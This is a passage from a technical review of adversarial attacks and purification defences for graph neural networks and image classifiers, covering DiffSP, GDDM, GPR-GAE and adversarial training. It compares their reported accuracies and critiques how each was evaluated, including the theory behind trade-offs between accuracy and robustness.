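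The DiffSP experiments covered whole-graph classification as well as node classification. The IMDB-BINARY dataset contains many small graphs linking actors who appeared together, each labeled as action or romance. PR-BCD, a gradient attack that saves memory by working on random blocks of possible edges, changed up to 20% of the edges. Under this attack, DiffSP had 74.1% accuracy and an undefended GCN had 50.9%. When the purifier was trained on a related film dataset instead, accuracy was 73.9%, so it had learned something general about such graphs.

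When PR-BCD changed 10% of the edges in Cora, accuracy was 75.1% with DiffSP and 55.6% without a defence. Against attacks meant to lower accuracy across the whole graph, DiffSP's lead over the best other defence on Cora was at most half a point. On Photo, an Amazon product network, DiffSP was about one point less accurate than the undefended GCN against randomly added edges and against a simple attack that links nodes of different classes. Luo and colleagues attribute this to many of these edges looking plausible.

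None of the nine attacks accounted for the purifier. The node tests were also transductive, so the diffusion model had trained on the clean graph it later had to recover. An adaptive attacker could look for harmful edges that keep the LID low, since DiffSP would add little noise to them.

### The Graph Defense Diffusion Model

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Defense Diffusion Model*, set p to 0, so their noise only deletes edges. The reverse process of their purifier, GDDM, starts from an empty graph and adds edges step by step. At each step, it samples which nodes should gain edges, based on how many edges each node has in the attacked graph and how many it has regained so far. The network then evaluates only pairs of these nodes, which greatly reduces computation. Its inputs are the nodes' edge counts, not their features, so it can also run on a graph with different features.

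After each step, a structure refiner removes every generated edge that isn't in the attacked graph:

Aₜ → A′ ⊙ Aₜ

A′ is the attacked graph and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so the output can never contain an edge that the attacker deleted. GDDM stops when the graph reaches a set size, between 70% and 95%, so in effect it selects which of the attacked graph's edges to keep.

A feature-based regulariser then removes the edges whose endpoints differ most in their features, provided at least one endpoint has few links. This is a fixed rule much like Jaccard-GCN's. He and colleagues chose it because GraD, a refined version of Metattack, tends to connect nodes with few links.

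The system depends far more on the refiner than on the regulariser. With 25% of Cora's edges changed by GraD, accuracy was 69.8% for the full system, 66.9% without the regulariser and 32.5% without the refiner. The diffusion model can help select edges from the attacked graph, but the graph it generates by itself is worse than no graph, since Jin and colleagues measured 62.1% accuracy for a GCN with no edges.

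Against local attacks such as Nettack, GDDM regenerates only the edges of the target nodes and keeps all others. This requires the defender to know which nodes are under attack. The table gives percentage accuracies on the target nodes after five changes per node.

| Defence | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 57.6 | 43.3 | 65.8 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 63.2 | 52.5 | 83.5 |
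| DiffSP | 74.5 | 78.5 | Out of memory |
| GDDM, targets unknown | 62.1 | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| GDDM, targets known | 78.7 | 81.5 | 86.9 |

Most of GDDM's advantage on Cora and Pubmed comes from being given the targets. Without them, GDDM did worse than Jaccard-GCN on both datasets. On Cora, Jaccard-GCN takes 0.009 seconds per training round, compared with 2.45 for GDDM and 23.64 for DiffSP.

He and colleagues describe these as poisoning attacks, but GDDM trains on a clean graph, which the defender could use instead of the poisoned one. The Pubmed test is more realistic because the purifier had trained only on Cora. But the training graph has to be similar. With known targets and five changes per node, a purifier trained on molecules gave 69.7% accuracy on Pubmed instead of 86.9%. Neither Nettack nor GraD was designed to counter GDDM. An attack that was could add edges between well-connected nodes,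 which the regulariser never removes.

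## A graph autoencoder trained only to restore edges

A graph autoencoder compresses each node into a short list of numbers, then uses these lists to predict which nodes share an edge. Lee and Park turned this design into a purifier called GPR-GAE. It learns to undo random edge changes made to a clean graph, without using labels, attacks or any information about the classifier. DiffSP also learns from random changes, but it adds more of them to the attacked graph before cleaning it, while GPR-GAE works directly on the attacked graph and gradually lowers the weight of edges that look false.

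### Why ordinary graph autoencoders blur an attack

The standard model, from *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (2016), uses a GCN to produce a list z for each node. To score a pair of nodes, it multiplies matching entries of their lists and adds up the products:

P(edge between u and v) = sigmoid(z_u · z_v)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so nodes with similar lists receive a high probability.

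Suppose each list has one entry, +1 for biology papers and −1 for physics papers, and each paper has one link to another paper on its own topic. Averaging a paper's entry with its neighbour's changes nothing. The entries for a biology paper u and a physics paper v have a product of −1, which gives an edge between them a probability of 27%. If an attacker links u to v, the average for u becomes (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 1/3, and the average for v becomes −1/3. The product rises to −0.11 and the probability to 47%. The false edge looks more genuine because it has made its own endpoints more alike. Lee and Park call this adversarial smoothing.

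An earlier purifier, *DefenseVGAE* (Zhang and Ma, 2020), trained this standard model on the attacked graph, kept the node pairs with the highest scores and trained a GCN on the result. When Nettack changed one edge per target on Cora, accuracy on the targets was 81.8%, compared with 54.8% for an undefended GCN. With five changes, it was 19.0%, compared with 3.6%. On Citeseer, Jaccard-GCN was more accurate than DefenseVGAE at every number of changes, with 39.4% against 20.6% at five. Smoothing may explain part of this weakness, but the autoencoder had also trained on the false edges as if they were real.

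### Damaging the training graph

Lee and Park train GPR-GAE on a clean graph and damage it afresh in every round, in three steps:

1. Edge injection adds random false edges, 1.5 times as many as the graph has real ones.
2. Edge masking hides a random 20% of the real edges and 20% of the false ones.
3. Edge reweighting gives each remaining edge a random weight, with the largest possible weight three times the smallest.

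A graph with 5,000 edges gains 7,500 false ones. Masking then removes 1,000 real and 1,500 false edges, so the purifier receives 4,000 real edges and 6,000 false ones.

This is far more damage than adversarial training can usefully include. The purifier can handle it because it learns only which edges belong to the original graph, not the node labels. The injected edges are random rather than chosen to cause errors, so the purifier can't specialise in one attack. But most random pairs of papers have little in common, so an attacker can choose false edges that are harder to recognise than the random ones.

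### Filters with a weight for each distance

To avoid smoothing, Lee and Park replaced the GCN with several Generalized PageRank (GPR) filters. Each filter combines information from different distances in the graph:

H_k = γ_{k,0} · H + γ_{k,1} · ÃH + γ_{k,2} · Ã²H + … + γ_{k,k} · ÃᵏH

H contains 128 numbers per node, computed from the node's own features. Multiplying by à replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its neighbours' rows, excluding its own. Doing this m times brings in information from m steps away. The coefficients γ are learned and can be negative.

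Negative coefficients let a filter detect contrast, for example by subtracting the average value of a paper's neighbours from the paper's own value. In the example above, a biology paper with only its genuine link gives 1 − 1 = 0. The attacked paper u has one neighbour at +1 and one at −1, so it gives 1 − 0 = 1. The filter therefore marks the endpoints of the false edge, whereas the GCN's averaging made their values more similar.

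GPR-GAE has eight filters. The first returns H, and the other seven reach from one to seven steps away and have 35 learned coefficients in total. The model concatenates the eight results, so each node is represented by 1,024 numbers.

The filter comes from GPRGNN, a classifier that uses only one such filter. Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training worked much better with GPRGNN than with a GCN, because training could adjust how much each distance counts. So the strongest adversarially trained model in the experiments below has the same kind of flexibility as the purifier.

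### Scoring edges and measuring the error

To score an edge between nodes i and j, GPR-GAE joins the two nodes' lists and reduces the result to 512 numbers, then to a score between 0 and 1. Swapping i and j can change the score, so GPR-GAE averages the scores from both orders to get the final score Â.

The training loss has two parts:

L = L_restore + 0.2 · L_sym

L_restore = (average over real edges of log(1 − Â)) + (average over injected edges of log Â)

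L_sym = average over all these edges of (Â_{i→j} − Â_{j→i})²

The restoration loss falls as real edges score closer to 1 and injected edges closer to 0. It averages the two groups separately, so the more numerous injected edges don't dominate. The symmetry loss penalises scores that depend on the order of the nodes.

Read literally, the restoration formula has its largest gradient on edges that already have the right score, whereas the usual cross-entropy loss, −log Â for real edges and −log(1 − Â) for injected ones, has its largest gradient on the mistakes. Both favor high scores for real edges and low scores for injected ones, and the published version may be a misprint.

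The loss also includes real edges hidden by masking, so the purifier learns to predict links missing from its input. On the test graph, however, it only changes the weights of the edges it receives. This keeps the computation proportional to the number of edges, but the purifier can't restore links the attacker has deleted.

Lee and Park train the model for 2,000 rounds and keep the version that best separates real edges from random ones at ten levels of injection. They don't need attacked graphs for this choice either.

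### Two updates by hand

At test time, the purifier f scores every edge of the current graph A and moves the weights towards the scores:

A ← A + α(Â − A), where Â = f(A, X)

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. The table shows one genuine edge and one injected edge over two updates, with α = 0.5 and made-up scores.

| | Genuine edge | Injected edge |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the attacked graph | 1 | 1 |
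| First score | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Weight after one update | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Second score | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Weight after two updates | 0.945 | 0.40 |

The injected edge scores lower the second time because its reduced weight weakens its effect on the filters, so its endpoints look more like their genuine neighbours again and less like each other. For a paper with two genuine links and one false one, the final weights in the table reduce the false neighbour's share of the average from a quarter to 0.40/3.29, or 12%.

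In their main experiments, Lee and Park use α = 1, so each new weight equals the latest score. The process stops after five updates, or earlier if an update changes the weights by no more than a thousandth of their overall size. On attacked versions of Cora, accuracy rose over successive updates and levelled off for all four step sizes they tried.

Random reweighting during training prepares the purifier for the fractional weights it produces, but only up to a ratio of three between edge weights. After a few updates, a genuine edge can easily weigh six times as much as a false one, which is outside the purifier's training range.

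The purifier passes the final weights to the classifier without rounding them to 0 or 1. Every operation therefore has a usable derivative, so an attacker can backpropagate through the purifier without substituting a differentiable approximation.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Repeated updates could in principle oscillate or drift. Lee and Park prove that they settle down if the purifier is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two nearby graphs closer together. There must be a constant L below 1 such that:

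‖f(A₁) − f(A₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖A₁ − A₂‖

Each update then shrinks the distance between two graphs to at most 1 − α(1 − L) times its previous value. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the updates converge to a graph A* that the purifier leaves unchanged. With α = 1 and L = 0.46, after five updates the graph's distance from A* is at most about 2% of what it was at the start.

This argument does not require A* to be the clean graph. For example, a purifier that deletes every edge has L = 0 and reaches its fixed point in one update, but it is useless. Lee and Park argue that an ideally trained purifier returns the clean training graph unchanged, so that graph is a fixed point, and that the same holds for similar test graphs. Real training only approximates this ideal, and the test graph contains new nodes.

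To check the assumption, they created 100 pairs of altered graphs from each test graph by adding random edges, and recorded the largest ratio of output distance to input distance. It ranged from 0.28 on Citeseer to 0.46 on Cora-ML.

These figures are weak evidence about the worst case. Suppose two graphs differ by one random edge, which the purifier scores at 0.4, and no other score changes much. The ratio is then about 0.4, so the test mainly measures how low the purifier scores random edges. An attacker looks for edges that score high, or that disturb the scores of other edges, and the ratio for those could be much larger.

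The results under attack suggest that a constant of 0.46 does not hold for every graph within the attacker's budget. If it did, five updates would make the clean and attacked graphs almost identical, and the classifier would do about equally well on both. But on Cora, its accuracy falls by 17 points under the strongest attack that Lee and Park tried.

### Adaptive attacks on Cora

Lee and Park trained the classifiers with 20 labeled papers per class and tested them on papers left out of training. They used PR-BCD to attack the purifier and classifier together. They also used LR-BCD, a version by Gosch and colleagues that limits the changes around each node as well as the total.

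The budget ε is a share of the edges around the test nodes, not of all the edges in the graph. Cora's test set has about 271 papers with an average of 3.9 links each, so a budget of 0.5 allows about 264 changes, which is roughly one per test paper, or 5% of the graph's edges.

The table shows accuracy in percent without an attack and under PR-BCD with a budget of 0.5. GAT and APPNP are also GNNs. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and APPNP combines information from several distances using fixed weights.

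| Classifier | Clean, undefended | Clean, with GPR-GAE | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, adversarially trained | Attacked, with GPR-GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 79.4 | 29.3 | 34.6 | 61.3 |
| GAT | 76.4 | 76.0 | 21.4 | 39.0 | 59.9 |
| GPRGNN | 81.4 | 81.6 | 33.1 | 48.5 | 64.2 |
| APPNP | 82.1 | 81.6 | 32.6 | 37.8 | 64.3 |

At an attack budget of 0.5, the best adversarially trained model, a GPRGNN, kept 48.5% accuracy, almost 16 points less than an ordinary GPRGNN behind the purifier. The gap was about nine points at smaller budgets (68.0% and 77.0% at 0.1, and 61.1% and 70.6% at 0.25). Without an attack, the adversarially trained model reached 79.5% and the purified system 81.6%. Adversarial training had used a budget of 0.2, so the attack at 0.5 was much larger than those the models had trained on.

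The attack was much weaker against the purifier when the changes around each node were limited, as in LR-BCD. Under LR-BCD with a budget of 0.5, GPRGNN had 75.6% accuracy with GPR-GAE, 62.8% with adversarial training and 44.2% without a defence. PR-BCD can add many false edges to one node, which probably leaves too little genuine structure for the purifier to detect.

At the largest budget, the edges may no longer help the purified classifier much, since it scored only two points higher on Cora than the edge-free GCN of Jin and colleagues. The comparison is rough because Jin and colleagues used a different version of the graph and different training labels. Lee and Park don't report results for an edge-free classifier.

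### One purifier for several classifiers

GPR-GAE's training doesn't involve a classifier, so the same purifier can protect all four classifiers. Their accuracy under the strongest attack ranged only from 59.9% to 64.3%. Lee and Park also tried classifiers with self-training, but robust accuracy changed little. The purifier never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.9 points. They noticed that classifiers with higher clean accuracy usually did better under attack, whatever their type.

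This is a stronger form of reuse than fine-tuned image purifiers offer, but it doesn't extend to other graphs, because the filters and edge scorer are trained on the features and links of a single graph.

GPR-GAE also beat adversarial training with each of the four classifiers on Citeseer, Cora-ML, Pubmed and Chameleon. Chameleon is a useful addition because it is heterophilic, with only 23% of its edges connecting nodes of the same class.

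### How strong the attack was

Lee and Park took some care in adapting the attack to their defence, comparing eight loss functions and three block sizes for PR-BCD. They attacked GPR-GAE with the loss that damaged it most, which differed from the one that worked best against the other models.

The updates may still have given the attack misleading gradients. PR-BCD gives candidate edges fractional weights during its search, but with α = 1 the purifier's first update replaces each weight with a score. A candidate with a weight of 0.01 could therefore come out of the purifier almost as strong as one with a weight of 1, and the gradient would be a poor guide to the effect of fully adding the edge. Lee and Park don't discuss this. Testing with an attack such as EvA, which needs only the system's outputs, would show whether it matters.

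### Attacks transferred from an undefended GCN

Lee and Park compared GPR-GAE with earlier purifiers only under transfer attacks because, they said, Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and GOOD-AT all make yes-or-no decisions or use other steps that block gradients, so each needs its own adaptive attack. They ran PR-BCD on a plain GCN and tested every defence on the altered graphs. The largest graph, OGB-arXiv, has 169,343 papers in 40 subject areas. The table shows accuracy in percent without an attack and under an attack with a budget of 0.5.

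| Defence | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | Pubmed, clean | Pubmed, attacked | OGB-arXiv, clean | OGB-arXiv, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 71.5 | 25.3 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 70.8 | 33.1 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 69.8 | 40.6 | 74.3 | 36.0 | 67.6 | 35.0 |
| SVD-GCN | 66.7 | 46.7 | 70.7 | 61.4 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| GOOD-AT | 68.1 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 68.9 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
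| GPR-GAE | 71.2 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 72.0 | 69.1 | 42.3 |

On Citeseer and Pubmed, GPR-GAE recovered about nine-tenths of the accuracy lost to the attack. On OGB-arXiv it recovered only about a quarter, even though the attacker knew nothing about the purifier. Lee and Park emphasise that GPR-GAE can run on OGB-arXiv at all, because it trains on 1% of the edges at a time and can purify in batches.

The ranking could change under adaptive attacks. Earlier researchers had built such attacks for the other three purifiers, so the comparison was possible, at least on the smaller graphs. GPR-GAE's lead over GOOD-AT is also much smaller on Pubmed (three points) than on Citeseer (ten).

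### Removing one part at a time

Lee and Park tested six variants of GPR-GAE on Citeseer, using the same transfer attack with a budget of 0.5. Replacing the filters with a two-layer GCN made the model perform much worse under attack, as expected from the smoothing argument. The full model also had better overall results than variants with self-loops (where each node counts as its own neighbour), without reweighting, with a third as many injected edges, or with filters that reach only two steps.

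A version with a single update had higher clean accuracy than the full model but lost more accuracy under attack. This supports repeated purification, but the single-update version also deleted every edge with a score below 0.1 instead of passing on fractional weights, so the test can't separate the effect of the extra updates from the effect of the fractional weights.

Another experiment tested, without any attack, whether the encoder could tell pairs of nodes that share a neighbour from pairs that have a direct link but no shared neighbour. Both kinds of pair are close together in the graph, so closeness alone isn't enough to tell them apart. GPR-GAE's filters did much better than a GCN and two other standard encoders, and they improved when their reach grew from two steps to seven.

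### The attack that ran out of memory

There are no adaptive attack results for OGB-arXiv. A gradient attack has to store GPR-GAE's description of every edge, including candidate edges, and Lee and Park found that this took too much memory. They write that this memory requirement "could be seen as an advantage".

Lee and Park used blocks of 3 million candidate edges on this graph, in addition to its 1.16 million existing edges. At 512 numbers per edge in each direction, a rough calculation puts the descriptions at about 17 gigabytes per update and 85 gigabytes for five updates, which is more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their graphics processor.

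But an attacker doesn't have to store all of this at once. With checkpointing, as in the attacks on diffusion purifiers, the attacker would keep only the edge weights after each update, about 4 million numbers. The attacker can also process the edges in batches, as the purifier does, which takes more time but requires no new technique. Lee and Park state that gradient attacks can't do this. But once the filters have run, each edge's score depends only on the lists of its two endpoints, so the attacker can add up the edges' contributions to the gradient one batch at a time.

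The memory limit therefore comes from one implementation of the attack and is not evidence of robustness, just as the slowness of the attack on PixelDefend was not. A transfer attack already reduces accuracy on OGB-arXiv to 42.3%, so an adaptive attack could well reduce it further.

### A later test by a competing team

Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, used GPR-GAE as a baseline for their purifier, ProGAP, which is designed to work across graphs. ProGAP trains an edge detector on one large attacked graph and then freezes it. For a new graph, it learns only small adjustments to the features of nodes that look vulnerable, such as those with few links.

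They tested poisoning, but Lee and Park had designed GPR-GAE for evasion. The table gives percentage accuracies on clean graphs and on graphs after Metattack changed 50% of their edges. The ProGAP figures are for a detector trained on Pubmed.

| Graph | GPR-GAE, clean | GPR-GAE, attacked | ProGAP, clean | ProGAP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 66.1 | 65.2 | 80.5 | 77.3 |
| Citeseer | 65.2 | 65.0 | 73.2 | 69.7 |
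| Cora-ML | 74.8 | 72.1 | 82.0 | 77.3 |
| Pubmed | 84.9 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 82.0 |

GPR-GAE lost almost no accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on Cora was very low even on the clean graph. Five other defences in the same experiment had clean accuracies between 77.8% and 82.5%, and Lee and Park had measured 79.4% for GPR-GAE with a GCN. Poisoning can't explain the difference, since the clean graph contains no attack. A classifier that made little use of the edges would have low and nearly constant accuracy, so the purifier may have been removing too much genuine structure. It may also have needed settings that Xue and colleagues didn't try, and they had an interest in their own method doing better.

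GPR-GAE was also slower, taking 29.5 seconds in total on Cora, compared with 4.1 for ProGAP. Xue and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on ProGAP and several older defences but not on GPR-GAE, so the evidence for GPR-GAE's 64.2% result on Cora still comes from attacks that its designers ran.

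## Whether separating the two jobs beats training one robust model

GPR-GAE outperforms adversarial training on Cora, which is the best evidence so far that separate modules should handle accuracy and robustness, at least on graphs. Lee and Park explain this result with a theorem about the loss that adversarial training minimises.

### The case for separation

Adversarial training of a GNN minimises the average loss over all nodes on the worst graph G′ within the budget. Lee and Park divide the nodes into two groups. A node counts as affected if the attacker has changed an edge within its reach, which for a two-layer GCN means within two steps. With λ as the share of unaffected nodes, the theorem reads:

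L = λ · (average loss of unaffected nodes on G) + (1 − λ) · max over G′ of (average loss of affected nodes on G′)

The first part is the accuracy term and the second is the robustness term. Giving the attacker a larger budget during training lowers λ and shifts the weight towards robustness. It also lets the attacker rewire some nodes so heavily that their old labels no longer fit, so the classifier learns from wrong labels. Most designers therefore train with small budgets, which leaves their classifiers weak against larger attacks.

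A purifier avoids this problem because its target is the clean graph, which stays correct however badly the input is damaged. It also has more training data. Cora provides only 140 labelled papers (20 in each of seven classes) for training the classifier, but thousands of edges for training the purifier. The classifier is never given a damaged graph and can use every detail of the clean one.

### How much the theorem proves

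The attack decides which nodes are affected, so the budget alone doesn't fix λ, although the formula is written as if it did. Suppose each of ten nodes has a loss of 0.2, and the budget allows either of two attacks. One raises the loss of two nodes to 3, for an overall average of 0.76. The other raises the loss of eight nodes to 1.5, for an overall average of 1.24. The attacker chooses the second, although the affected nodes have a higher average loss under the first. The affected and unaffected groups are therefore known only once the attacker has maximized the overall loss, so the maximum can't be confined to one term. The formula correctly describes the loss under the chosen attack, but it doesn't divide the training problem into two independent ones.

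For some GNNs, the accuracy term almost vanishes. Lee and Park set up GPRGNN to combine information from up to ten steps away. In a graph like Cora, ten steps probably reach most of the other papers, so changing a single edge makes nearly every node "affected" and λ is close to zero. The adversarially trained GPRGNN still had 79.5% clean accuracy, so something other than the accuracy term must have preserved it.

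Two terms in a loss conflict only if lowering one raises the other, so the fact that a loss averages them doesn't show that they conflict. For example, the loss of an ordinary pet classifier is a weighted average of its loss on cats and its loss on dogs, and training usually lowers both.

Lee and Park's own results on Cora show little sign of this. Adversarial training changed clean accuracy by between −2.2 and +1.3 points compared with self-training alone on the same classifiers. Adding GPR-GAE to the self-trained classifiers changed it by between −0.9 and +0.2 points. Most of these differences are within the reported spread between runs. The purifier's advantage was its accuracy under attack, which the theorem doesn't explain.

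### A trade-off that binds every classifier

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a task in which the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. It has one strong feature, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean η·y and standard deviation 1.

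With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03·y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change each feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move every weak feature's mean from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, and then the sign of the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

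No classifier can have the best of both. Among 1,000 unattacked inputs, about 50 have a misleading strong feature. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 10 errors, so it must label at least 40 of these 50 correctly by trusting the weak features. But an attacked input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like one of those 50 from the other class. The classifier therefore gets at least 80% of such attacked inputs wrong, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, if the error rate on clean inputs is at most e and the strong feature is right with probability p, then:

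robust accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and more training data doesn't raise it.

A purifier followed by a classifier, f(g(x)), is a function from inputs to labels, so this limit applies to it too. The attacked input and its unattacked double are identical, so no purifier can distinguish them. Separating the two jobs can even make matters worse. A classifier trained only for accuracy relies on the weak features, which a purifier would have to remove. Without them, a classifier that had learned to use only their average could do no better than guess.

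One objection to separating the two jobs is that the purifier can remove details the classifier needs. If it turns a cat and a dog into the same image, no later classifier can tell them apart. Training a purifier without labels doesn't teach it which details determine the label, so it may discard them, much as resizing a web page erased the letters an agent needed to read. A single network trained on labels can learn to keep those details.

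This objection concerns what separation can achieve in principle, but training rarely comes close to the best possible classifier. Two modules might still outperform one network because each has an easier problem to solve or more data to learn from.

### Whether real images force the trade-off

The two classes in this artificial task overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether image classes also overlap. For every CIFAR-10 training image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest change in any pixel value. The smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 brightness steps, while the usual attack can change each value by at most 8. On the other three datasets they examined, the smallest distance was also at least three times the usual attack limit, apart from a handful of duplicated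 or very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are more than twice the attack budget apart. This classifier picks the class that has the nearest possible image to the input. An attacked cat image is at most 8 steps from a cat image and at least 46 from an image of anything else, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in these tasks.

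The proof assumes access to every possible image of a cat, not only the few thousand in the training set. It therefore shows that a robust classifier exists, but not how to find one. The separation between classes was also measured on samples, and the full range of natural images may contain closer pairs from different classes.

*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives one reason why a robust model could be hard to find. If two groups of points are just far enough apart, many lines separate them accurately, but only one keeps the greatest distance from both groups. To find that line, a learner needs examples close to the edges of the groups, and these may be rare. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, which fit this explanation, the most robust training methods did much better on training images than on test images, both with and without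 an attack. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap and improved both kinds of test accuracy for two of the methods.

### The evidence from graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues compared graph defences under adaptive attacks and found that, on Cora ML, the models with higher clean accuracy were also more robust. They caution that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness might still appear with stronger defences.

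This comparison has two further weaknesses. The robustness score is the area under an accuracy curve that starts at clean accuracy, so a more accurate model scores higher even if it loses accuracy just as fast. Most of the models compared were also no more robust than an undefended GCN. Poor models can be worse at both accuracy and robustness even if the best possible models have to trade one for the other.

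Changing only the training is a more direct test, and Gosch and colleagues nearly did this with GPRGNN. Its adjustable filter lets training change both how information spreads through the graph and what the model does with that information. The table gives accuracy on new nodes, in percent, without an attack and under an adaptive PR-BCD attack with a budget of 0.25. WikiCS is a graph of Wikipedia articles, and Squirrel is a heterophilic graph.

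| Graph | Clean, normal training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, normal training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 74.2 | 72.6 | 45.9 | 64.3 |
| Cora | 81.8 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Cora-ML | 83.5 | 82.5 | 46.6 | 69.0 |
| Pubmed | 78.8 | 80.4 | 42.7 | 68.8 |
| WikiCS | 72.8 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Squirrel | 40.4 | 38.4 | 15.3 | 28.9 |

Clean accuracy changed by two points or less on every graph and rose on two of them, while accuracy under attack rose by 4 to 26 points. Adversarial training also included self-training, which may have offset some loss of clean accuracy. The shortage of labels may also have limited the loss, since most of these graphs provide only 20 labelled nodes per class. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training data is scarce, but that this gain becomes a loss as the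 amount of data grows.

The gains also appear in certified accuracy. Using the random edge changes of Bojchevski and colleagues, Gosch and colleagues certified Citeseer predictions against three added edges. Certified accuracy was 1.7% for a GCN, 44.1% for a normally trained GPRGNN and 69.1% for a GPRGNN trained on attacks that limit the changes around each node.

Without that limit on the attacker, GPRGNN learned to almost ignore the edges of a small example graph, which makes a model very robust but wastes the information in the graph, whereas the model trained with the limit still used the edges. This supports Lee and Park's warning about training on excessive perturbations, but Gosch and colleagues solved the problem by restricting the attacker, without adding a second module.

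GPR-GAE nevertheless did much better than adversarially trained GPRGNNs in Lee and Park's tests. The two systems differ in size, training signal and how much their training graphs were damaged, so the lead can't be attributed to separation alone. A useful control would be a single network of the same total size that learns to restore edges and predict labels at once. On OGB-arXiv, only adversarial training has results under an adaptive attack. Training GPRGNN on attacks with a 10% budget roughly doubled the number of edge changes an attacker needed to push its accuracy below that of a network that doesn't use edges.

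### From detecting attacks to classifying them

Some purifiers, such as MagNet, also reject suspicious inputs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust at a budget of ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, so rejecting inputs reliably may be harder than it looks.

Suppose a detector labels a clean cat picture correctly and, for every version within 8 brightness steps, either answers "cat" or rejects it. A classifier built from this detector receives a version changed by at most 4 steps. If the detector accepts this version, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within 4 steps of the input for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original picture is within that range. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the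 original, so the detector labels it "cat".

The proof requires such an image to exist but sets no limit on how long the search can take. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with up to nine settings within 4 steps. That gives up to 9³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with over 2,900 digits, so nobody could run this classifier.

Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction uses the detector as it is and needs no further training data. Data, more than computation, seems to limit robustness at present. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but the resulting models fail on new images. A detector with very high reported robustness would therefore imply a breakthrough in classification from the same data. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known. One detector's reported 75% accuracy at an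 ℓ2 budget of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 had not been tested against an adaptive attack.

The reduction also works in reverse, though the resulting detector rejects some clean images. Certified defences, whose figures can't be inflated by weak attacks, match the predicted factor of two closely. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The limit proved by Tsipras and colleagues therefore extends to detectors, at twice the budget. (The paper gives half the budget, but its own theorem implies twice.)

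This construction is unnecessary for purifiers, because f(g(x)) returns a label at the full budget. Their reported accuracies are therefore directly comparable with those of adversarial training, and a large lead is a reason to check whether the evaluation used a weak attack. For example, MimicDiffusion's reported 92.7% on CIFAR-10 fell below 28% when the attack used exact gradients.

If data is the main limit, purifiers have an advantage because they can learn from unlabelled images. But a diffusion model used for purification can also help adversarial training by generating additional images. Nie and colleagues note that others had already used generative models this way, and that diffusion models worked best.

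### Attacks unseen in training

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 against three types of attack. They also tested classifiers trained on each type and methods designed for unseen attacks. The table includes two of the methods for unseen attacks. One of these, perceptual adversarial training, limits how different an image looks instead of how far its pixel values move. All figures are percentages.

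| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | StAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Trained on ℓ2 attacks | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Trained on StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| Adv. CRAIG | 83.2 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 49.6 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

Adversarial training transfers poorly between types of attack. The model trained on images distorted by StAdv had almost no accuracy under the two attacks that change pixel values.

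DiffPure's row is less reliable. Its figures come from attacks that use adjoint gradients, and they show it beating every classifier even on the attack that classifier was trained on, by more than 20 points in two cases. *ADBM* (2024) also describes earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure as insufficient. In tests with better gradients and a different classifier, DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 is 47% to 48%, about the same as the 49.0% for training on ℓ∞ attacks.

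If the other two figures fell by as much, DiffPure would score about 48% under the ℓ2 attack and 32% under StAdv. It would still far outperform a model trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but it would do worse than perceptual adversarial training under StAdv. Its advantage on unseen attacks is therefore probably real but smaller than the table shows. The advantage doesn't extend to every attack, since smooth perturbations defeated DiffPure almost completely.

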